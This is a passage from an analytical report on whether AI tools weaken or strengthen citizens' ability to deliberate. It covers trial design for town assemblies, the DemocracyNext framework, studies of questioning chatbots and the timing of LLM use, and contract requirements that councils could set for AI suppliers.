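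With ten people per table and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each group then needs about 570 people, so the trial needs 1,140 in total, or 12 assemblies of 100. Nobody has established the right value of ρ for this kind of test. If it were 0.15, the trial would need 19 assemblies. If each half of an assembly deliberated together instead of at separate tables, no number of participants in that assembly would be enough, because researchers could not separate the effect of AI from other differences between the two halves.

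People will also drop out, and if a fifth of participants miss the final test, the study will need 15 assemblies instead of 12. The researchers would need to pay people to return, because those who have become most dependent on AI may be the least willing to take a test without it. If scores before and after the assembly have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample by 36%, to about ten assemblies.

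No single town could run this trial, but ten could together if they gave the same test, used the lottery to assign AI to tables and agreed in advance how to analyse the results. They could then combine results that would each be inconclusive alone. The towns should also use the AI in the same way, for example by having it answer questions directly. If it answered questions in one town and coached people in another, a loss of judgement in the first could cancel out a gain in the second.

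The biggest practical difficulty may be keeping the comparison group away from AI, since most US adults already use LLMs. Suppose 40% of the comparison group used a chatbot at home as much as the AI group did in the assembly, with the same effect. The difference between the groups would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12, and the trial would need almost three times as many people to detect it. Organisers could ask the comparison group not to use AI for the assembly's issues, but they would still have to record how many used it anyway.

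Such a trial would take a year or more, and companies would release new models in the meantime, so its results would apply more to a way of using AI than to any particular model. For a faster warning, a government could give the same kind of unaided test to about 400 randomly chosen people every year. By the formula above, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 from one year to the next, but it wouldn't show whether AI was responsible.

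The final test, six months after the assembly, would help show whether any loss of judgement lasts. If the AI group did worse the day after the assembly but had caught up six months later, the loss was temporary. If the gap had widened, and the people who had fallen furthest behind were now using AI more, that would be the first direct evidence that weaker ability leads to more reliance. Finding no difference would also be useful, because with about 570 people in each group, the trial could rule out a loss larger than roughly 0.14 standard deviations. A single assembly of 100 people could not rule out a loss of 0.35 standard deviations.

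## When does AI strengthen people's ability to deliberate?

Towns that ran such a trial would have to decide what their AI does, and some uses may make residents better at deliberating. An AI can translate for a newcomer, ask a resident why she opposes the housing, or write her speech for her. All three uses help people take part, but they differ greatly in how much thinking they leave people to do.

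### Seven capacities and three kinds of automation

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, offer a way to tell such uses apart. They wrote the framework for DemocracyNext, and would judge a tool by whether people are more capable at the end of a process than at the start. They list seven capacities that deliberation exercises:

- Self-reflection: examining one's own values and beliefs, and being open to changing one's mind.
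- Reasoning: weighing evidence, expertise and competing claims.
- Dialogue: listening, responding, taking turns and giving reasons.
- Vulnerability: sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences.
- Collaboration: moving from individual views to a shared judgement.
- Imagination: picturing alternatives concretely enough to discuss them.
- Facilitation: guiding a group so that everyone can contribute.

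DemocracyNext also distinguishes three classes of automation. Automating transcription, translation and scheduling has almost no downside, because it saves time without removing work that people would learn from. Automating a first summary or a shortened list of questions has a real downside, but can be worth it when time is short, provided that participants can challenge the result. Automation defeats its own purpose when it takes over facilitation, the encounter with another person, or sense-making (figuring out together what the group thinks).

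These classifications mostly come from reasoning, not measurement. Krakauer's distinction between tools that build an ability and tools that replace it depends on what people can do without the tool, and DemocracyNext acknowledges that no one has tested this for many tools. It also assumes that doing a task builds the ability to do it, but the evidence from assemblies that this holds for reasoning is weak. One of the framework's four authors co-founded Dembrane, and the framework includes Dembrane's software among its examples of good use.

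### One assembly weekend

Suppose 50 residents spend a weekend advising the council on the forest. The table sorts their tasks into the three classes, extending DemocracyNext's reasoning to tasks it did not classify.

| Task | What AI does | Likely class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the ecologist's talk | Translates and captions it | Nearly free | Softening residents' angry replies would be self-defeating |
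| Reading the evidence | Turns a long report into a podcast | Costly but sometimes worthwhile | It is nearly free for someone who would never have opened the report |
| Questioning experts | Cuts 60 questions to ten | Costly but sometimes worthwhile | Merging duplicates is nearly free; inventing the questions is self-defeating |
| Talking in small groups | Privately tells a new facilitator who hasn't spoken | Nearly free | Deciding who speaks would be self-defeating |
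| Finding themes | Drafts a first summary | Costly but sometimes worthwhile | Presenting it as the group's conclusion would be self-defeating |
| Writing recommendations | Corrects the grammar | Nearly free | Supplying the reasons would be self-defeating |

Whether an AI summary supports deliberation or replaces part of it can depend on the group. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 assembly members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. This gave them a common starting point that they would have struggled to create themselves. But if eight residents share a language and have time to talk, the same kind of summary could replace their own discussion of which ideas belong together. One facilitator told DemocracyNext that grouping ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others said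 that the group lost energy when AI did it. These observers are experienced, but nobody compared similar groups with and without the summary.

Whether AI strengthens residents' ability to deliberate also depends on what they do with the time it saves. If AI sorts their ideas in two minutes and they spend the afternoon disputing the result, they may get more practice than if they had sorted the ideas themselves. They get less practice if the organiser sends them home at lunchtime instead.

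Even a tool that only asks questions can take over some of the thinking. At assemblies in Japan, members have used an app called Cartographer after an expert's talk to record what they think and what they don't yet understand. Their table then reviews everyone's answers on a screen before the discussion. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns that the order of questions and the wording of summaries shape people's thoughts. He calls the worst outcome "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that a well-designed system composes a coherent view for someone and presents it as that person's own.

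### AI that argues back

An AI that asks questions is meant to make people find and repair the weak points in their own reasoning. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) illustrate what ordinary chatbots do instead. When they asked ChatGPT, as a child might, how to convince parents to buy a new smartphone, it gave a strategy for persuading them without asking how old the child was or why the old phone wouldn't do.

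Musi and colleagues propose an AI that speaks as four "parrots". A Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, a Cynical parrot rebuts her arguments, an Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and an Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. The parrots don't have to reason flawlessly, as long as they help the user reason better. The researchers tried the instructions for these roles on three models but didn't test them on users. Their sample conversations show how easily questioning the user can turn into supplying her arguments. When the user says that all her friends have new phones, the Eclectic parrot suggests that practical benefits, such as help with schoolwork, would make a stronger case. The user might well adopt that argument without having looked for one herself.

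The experiment by Li and colleagues is the best test of the idea in politics, because the questioning chatbot improved people's later discussions without it. Answering similar questions in writing, without AI, didn't significantly improve the discussions. The written exercise made people less sure that they understood the policy and left their views slightly more extreme than those of a group that had watched an unrelated video.

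Written reflection seemed to help mainly the participants who already wrote the best messages, while the chatbot raised scores for participants at all levels. This supports the idea that people benefit when something responds to their reasoning.

The chatbot may mainly have given its users some of the benefits of discussion earlier. Before the groups met, 30% of its users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of the video group. By the end, the average change was about the same in both, and most differences in participants' self-reported attitudes and understanding had disappeared. Better discussions are still valuable, but the experiment can't show that anyone would deliberate better the following week. Everyone in a group had also prepared the same way, whereas at a public meeting perhaps two people in ten would have used the chatbot.

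*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which students on a research methods and statistics course used a Socratic AI for a semester. They showed no gain on a standardised test of critical thinking. A semester may be too short to improve a general skill, but the students may also have failed to improve because they most often used the AI to confirm what they already thought. They also became no better at reasoning about how AI might influence people's beliefs, a skill residents need when a chatbot advises them.

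Another design makes it harder for users to avoid doing the work themselves. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called MAIKE that looks for weaknesses in a student's essay, asks about one of them, and helps the student plan a revision. Its instructions forbid it to write any of the essay. In a study with 65 secondary-school students, 56% of the dialogue with MAIKE was about ideas, compared with 44% for an ordinary chatbot using the same model. About 40% of all the students improved their essays. Those who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to improve more, but this may be because keener students do more of both.

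The students had AI throughout, so the study can't show whether they could later argue better without it. MAIKE also doesn't check facts, so a resident could use a tool like it to build a well-organised argument around a false flood estimate.

AI can also train the people who run discussions. In *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people practised facilitation techniques, such as connecting what different speakers had said, in simulated group conversations. Half received AI feedback. Everyone then facilitated a new simulated discussion about immigration without feedback. The two groups chose suitable techniques about equally well, scoring 0.63 if they had received feedback during practice and 0.64 if they hadn't. With six people in each group, the study could have missed a substantial benefit or harm from the feedback. Both groups practised with AI characters and were tested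 in a simulation, so the study also can't show whether simulated practice helps people facilitate discussions with real participants.

### Slowing people down

Asking an AI for several options instead of one recommendation is supposed to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgement is pulled towards the first suggestion they see. Enríquez and colleagues list this among their safeguards but give no evidence that it works. DemocracyNext is sceptical, because being offered three scenarios can limit what people consider while seeming to give them more choice. If a chatbot suggests clearing all of the forest, half of it or a third, residents may never think of using the rail yard instead. They could guard against this by writing down their own options before asking the chatbot.

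Delacroix (2025) argues in *Designing with Uncertainty* that people need places to try out half-formed thoughts before they defend a position in public. Unions, religious communities and civic associations used to provide such places, but they have declined, and social media rewards certainty. She suggests that a suitably designed AI might provide another.

Delacroix's design relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. More information could settle how many homes would flood, but people who agree on every fact can still reasonably differ over what the forest means to the town. She calls the second kind hermeneutic uncertainty. A chatbot that reports being 80% confident helps only with the first. For the second, she suggests showing separate answers from several models trained on different data, so that users can see the value judgements behind each. She also suggests that communities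 should be able to experiment with how the system expresses doubt.

Nobody has tested this design, and it would work only if the models' answers differed in substance. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on their own software produced opinions as similar to one another as those from the platform's own agents. A resident who consulted three commercial chatbots might therefore get the same answer in different words and feel surer of it. Training models on deliberately different material would address this, but would cost much more.

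Better evidence supports having people start without AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision about a civic problem, using a set of documents that varied in trustworthiness. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use an LLM during the first third of that time, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

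People who had 30 minutes wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents when they started without the LLM than when they had it from the start. When people had only ten minutes, those with the LLM from the start wrote the better essays. Extra time greatly helped people who started without the LLM but hardly helped the others.

One of the 30-minute groups comes close to a test of unaided work. Its members had the LLM for the first ten minutes and worked alone for the other 20, yet their essays were worse than those of people who had started alone. They may have relied on the LLM's account of the documents and never read them properly. This result supports Mor Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts before turning to AI more strongly than the co-writing experiments could. But it doesn't show that consulting AI late is better than never consulting it, and participants didn't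 discuss the problem with anyone. It would be sensible for a weekend assembly to keep the chatbot closed until residents have read the evidence, though a councillor with ten minutes before a vote might do better to open it immediately.

Participants can also check the AI's work at the end of the process. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes the most detailed version of this check. Software would link each clause of an AI summary to the contributions behind it, then test a link by removing a contribution and generating the summary again. If the sentence about Mill Road disappears when the engineer's letter is removed, the letter probably produced it. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, people whose views are under-represented would get extra challenges, and the group could veto the whole text.

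This proposal is also untested, and it depends on people checking. Few Habermolt users corrected their agents. Assembly members may do better, because the organiser can set aside an hour for checking and they can compare notes. Without that hour, the veto could become a formality.

### The argument for scale

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should support deliberation at scale because existing methods offer either real discussion to a few people or shallow participation to many. Citizens' assemblies, for example, typically have 50 to 200 members. AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, and each additional participant would cost little. The price of running a model at a given level of quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. In their view, AI could do all of this without reaching conclusions for people.

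They distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have already written from AI that generates a consensus statement, which they think risks replacing deliberation. This distinction is hard to maintain because the Habermas Machine generates statements, yet they also cite it as evidence that LLMs can identify agreement.

They also warn that people who rely on an LLM to form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and less ability to reason independently, when deliberation is supposed to improve both. An AI might even produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. They recommend offering several options, keeping AI optional, requiring people to validate what it writes, and adding friction. They concede that existing studies show that parts of the system can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably everywhere.

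AI reduces the effort that deliberation takes, but this also invites over-reliance. Enríquez and colleagues respond that AI should make information easier to get without shortening the thinking. But a summary of opposing views makes information easier to get and also shortens the thinking, since reading those views is part of it.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to reach many people without that trade-off. A thousand residents could each prepare with a questioning chatbot, then hold about 333 three-person chats at once. The council would probably still need an AI summary to combine the results, with all its risks, but the residents would at least have exchanged reasons with each other first.

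### Who would pay for it?

A company that sells directly to users has little reason to make them work harder, because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't notice. People also tend to approve of conversations that risk disempowering them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, the timing of access to the LLM affected people's performance but hardly changed how they rated their own critical thinking.

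People who have set out to learn may be more willing to accept AI feedback. In the facilitation study by Jiang and colleagues, participants who received AI feedback became less comfortable with facilitating, while those who practised without it became more comfortable. The feedback group had started out more comfortable, which may explain part of the difference. Yet when participants saw both versions, they overwhelmingly preferred the one with feedback. Schools, facilitator training programmes and assembly organisers are therefore more likely to buy such a tool than someone who wants a letter written quickly.

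Such a tool can be cheap to build. Li and colleagues made theirs by writing instructions for an openly available model. Testing the tool and employing staff who understand the results cost more, and residents also have to give their time. Councils may object, because they often buy AI to save money. DemocracyNext notes that suppliers have to win tenders and reduce costs, and that the bodies commissioning them favour short-term benefits. Software that saves 200 hours of staff time will look better in a tender than software that adds an hour to every meeting.

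Public bodies could change this by asking for different things. Weinberg describes how purchases go wrong now: officials without technical staff write loose specifications, the accountability clauses can't be enforced, and nobody uses the right to audit the algorithm, if the contract includes one. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but AI for deliberation has almost no standards. He suggests several requirements that a council could put in a contract:

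- Independent tests must show that the tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human summarisers do. Failure should rule it out.
- Participants must be able to see how the tool classified their contributions, and correct the summary before officials receive it.
- The supplier must pass a proper audit before the council renews the contract.
- The supplier may not use residents' contributions for other commercial purposes without democratic approval.

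A council could check the first requirement by giving the tool and a human team the same 10,000 comments, including 200 about one neighbourhood's worry, and seeing whether each summary mentions that worry. It should repeat the test with other concerns, since a supplier could tune its tool to pass a single test. The cost of testing might drive out small suppliers. Weinberg's call for governments and foundations to fund open-source platforms could help, because public money could pay for one test of a free tool on behalf of every town that wants to use it.

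These requirements protect the record of what residents said, but a tool could meet all of them while residents became worse at reasoning. To apply DemocracyNext's standard, buyers would also have to require tests of how well residents reason without the tool. Towns that buy the same tool could require the supplier to contribute to a joint trial.

A contract should also let the town stop using the AI. DemocracyNext warns that prices may rise or a supplier may withdraw its model, and a town can then carry on only if it has kept its own skills. The council could hold one session a year without AI, in which residents facilitate and sort the themes themselves. If they couldn't manage it, the council would find out while it still had experienced facilitators to teach them.
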